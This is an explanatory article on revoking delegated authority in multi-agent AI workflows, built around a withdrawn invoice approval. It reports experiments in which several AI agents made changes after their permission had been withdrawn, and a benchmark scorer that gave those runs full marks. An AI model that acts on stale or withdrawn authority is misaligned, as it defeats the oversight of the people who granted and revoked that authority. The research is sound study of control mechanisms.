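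| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available | Runs that checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

GPT nearly always checked the original decision, and it almost stopped making unauthorised changes. The other models improved little or not at all. Models receive notices without requesting them, but a notice can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had ordered the change before the notice could arrive.

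Dana's company can also send notice of the withdrawal directly to every service that might accept A-118. According to Tallam, a protocol by Chen delivers such notices within one second. A notice received at 10:07:01 would stop the payment at 10:09 without a lookup. But if the notice gets lost, the bank won't know it missed one, so tokens still need short lifetimes as a fallback. With five-minute tokens, the exposure lasts about a second if the notice arrives and at most five minutes if it gets lost, provided that the server issuing the tokens has been told of the withdrawal.

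An ordinary test can miss this kind of failure. Santos-Grueiro added revocable permissions to three tasks from τ-bench, a public test in which agents serve shop customers, and withdrew the permission just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full marks. The scorer compares only the final state of the database, so a return made after permission was withdrawn gets the same score as a permitted one.

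### Between the check and the payment

Even a lookup immediately before the payment leaves a gap. The bank could receive "active" at 10:07:00.0, Dana could withdraw approval at 10:07:00.2, and the bank could pay at 10:07:00.4. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation, which requires the service to find at least one complete, current approval for the exact action in the same indivisible step that carries the action out.

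That is straightforward if one database holds both the approvals and the payments, because a withdrawal then has to come either before or after the whole step. But Dana's company holds the approval and the bank holds the money, so they need an intermediate step:

1. The bank sends the exact payment to the approval service at Dana's company.
2. The service checks that A-118 still stands and issues a reservation, which names the payment and works once, for one second.
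3. The bank uses up the reservation and records the payment in a single transaction.

A reservation is a very short-lived copy, and it stays valid even if the authorisation is withdrawn. If its lifetime is τ and the two companies' clocks are each accurate to within ε, the bank can use it for at most τ + 2ε after the service issues it. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. If the service issued the reservation at 10:07:00.0 and Dana withdrew her authorisation at 10:07:00.2, the bank could still use the reservation for about another 0.8 seconds. Her company could show the payment as "in progress" during that time, so she doesn't assume she has stopped it.

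Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation method with simpler ones in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. When the approval was withdrawn after the last check, a check of the ticket's version and two kinds of fresh lookup all let the change through. The reservation method stopped it every time, because the approval service refused to issue a reservation. In all these runs, the withdrawal came before any reservation existed. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during a reservation's lifetime only in a simulation with a logical clock, so the 0.8-second case rests mainly on the mathematical proof.

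The method is fast enough for payments. The complete path took about 47–57 milliseconds, and the general-purpose checking software took on average less than one millisecond longer than a checker written for the task. Very short reservations can expire before the service uses them. With 16 simultaneous workers on different targets, about 96% of operations finished within a reservation of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. Those tests ran on machines in one data-centre zone. A bank in another country would need longer reservations, which would also lengthen the time during which withdrawing permission has no effect.

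After a refusal, the agent needs to know what it may do instead. In coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish to the live system, but the instructions named a separately approved test system as a fallback. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published there in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The "until_then" field in Dana's standing permission has the same purpose, with an instruction for C to hold the invoice and ask.

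### Withdrawing one delegation from a network

When Dana withdraws her own approval, everyone loses the authority to pay invoice 118. Deciding who loses authority is harder when an agent in the middle of the chain withdraws a permission it passed on. Suppose A lets B and D read this supplier's invoices. Both pass that permission to C, and C passes it to its helper, E. If B withdraws the permission it gave C, C still has permission through D.

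VERA, by a different team from the one behind delegation_chain, defines who should lose authority in such a network. Let G be the network of delegations, e the withdrawn one, and reach(G) the set of agents that some unbroken route connects to the original source. The agents that lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except for". An agent is in T only if every route to it used the withdrawn delegation.

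| Withdrawn handoff | Who should lose permission | Who loses it if software cuts off everyone downstream |
|---|---|---|
| B to C | Nobody | C and E |
| A to B | B | B, C and E |
| B to C and D to C together | C and E | C and E |

The two withdrawals in the last row have to be calculated together. Neither one alone cuts off any agent, because the other route remains. Software that handles them separately and adds up the results would therefore leave C and E with access. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on randomly generated networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

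Software can also revoke too little. If the registry at Dana's company lists only A, B and D, a withdrawal processed locally never reaches C and E at the other company. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals in LangGraph workflows they had built. Cutting off everyone downstream gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and local processing did so in 49.0%. Local processing failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary. VERA was right every time, but it also defined the right answer, so its score shows that the software follows the definition but not whether the definition suits every company.

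VERA would need changes to suit Dana's payment, because it treats any one surviving route as enough, whereas the bank needs both P-7 and A-118. If software treated these two records as alternatives, the standing permission would keep the payment authorised after Dana had withdrawn her approval. Liu and colleagues say that policies requiring several approvals need a different formula. The network must also cover only one permission at a time, or C's right to read invoices could preserve its right to pay them.

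VERA lets a recipient verify the result from signed records, without a central server. Each agent's company signs a complete list of the delegations that the agent has accepted, so nobody can make the agent appear cut off by hiding a surviving route. Verification took about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000, and is needed only when a withdrawal arrives, not at every tool call. VERA does not cover delivery of the withdrawal, so a bank that never hears that A-118 has been withdrawn can apply the formula correctly and still pay.

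### Authority over the whole job

Dana's late payment can pass a separate check at every step even though nobody had authority to pay invoice 118 after 10:07. A had authority when it handed over to B at 10:00, B had authority at 10:05, and C's token was valid at 10:09. Tallam argues that authorisation in such systems is a property of the whole workflow, from the person's request through every handoff and access to the final result, and that checks at individual boundaries are necessary but not sufficient.

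Combining results raises a similar problem. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, and the retrieval agent has no access to a restricted memo about one of them. Every document it reads is permitted, but if the final summary doesn't mention the gap, the analyst will take a partial answer for a complete one. Permission to read each source separately also doesn't settle whether the analyst may see what the sources reveal together, a question Tallam considers unsolved in general.

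Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI and supports the argument with faults found in a production AI platform. In one, a user's session failed to connect to a particular workspace, and the gateway silently fell back to a login that covered more than that workspace. The developers fixed it by making the request fail instead. The evidence is preliminary, and Tallam sets out requirements rather than a finished design. But the same kind of fault would let the bank fall back on C's general login when it can't check A-118.

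One of those requirements applies after a mistake. If the bank pays at 10:09 on a stale token, A may tell Dana's manager that the invoice is settled, the accounting system may close it, and another agent may use the new balance to plan next week's payments. Revoking C's token at that point doesn't correct any of this. Dana's company has to ask for the money back, and it needs records linking the payment to every later result that relied on it.
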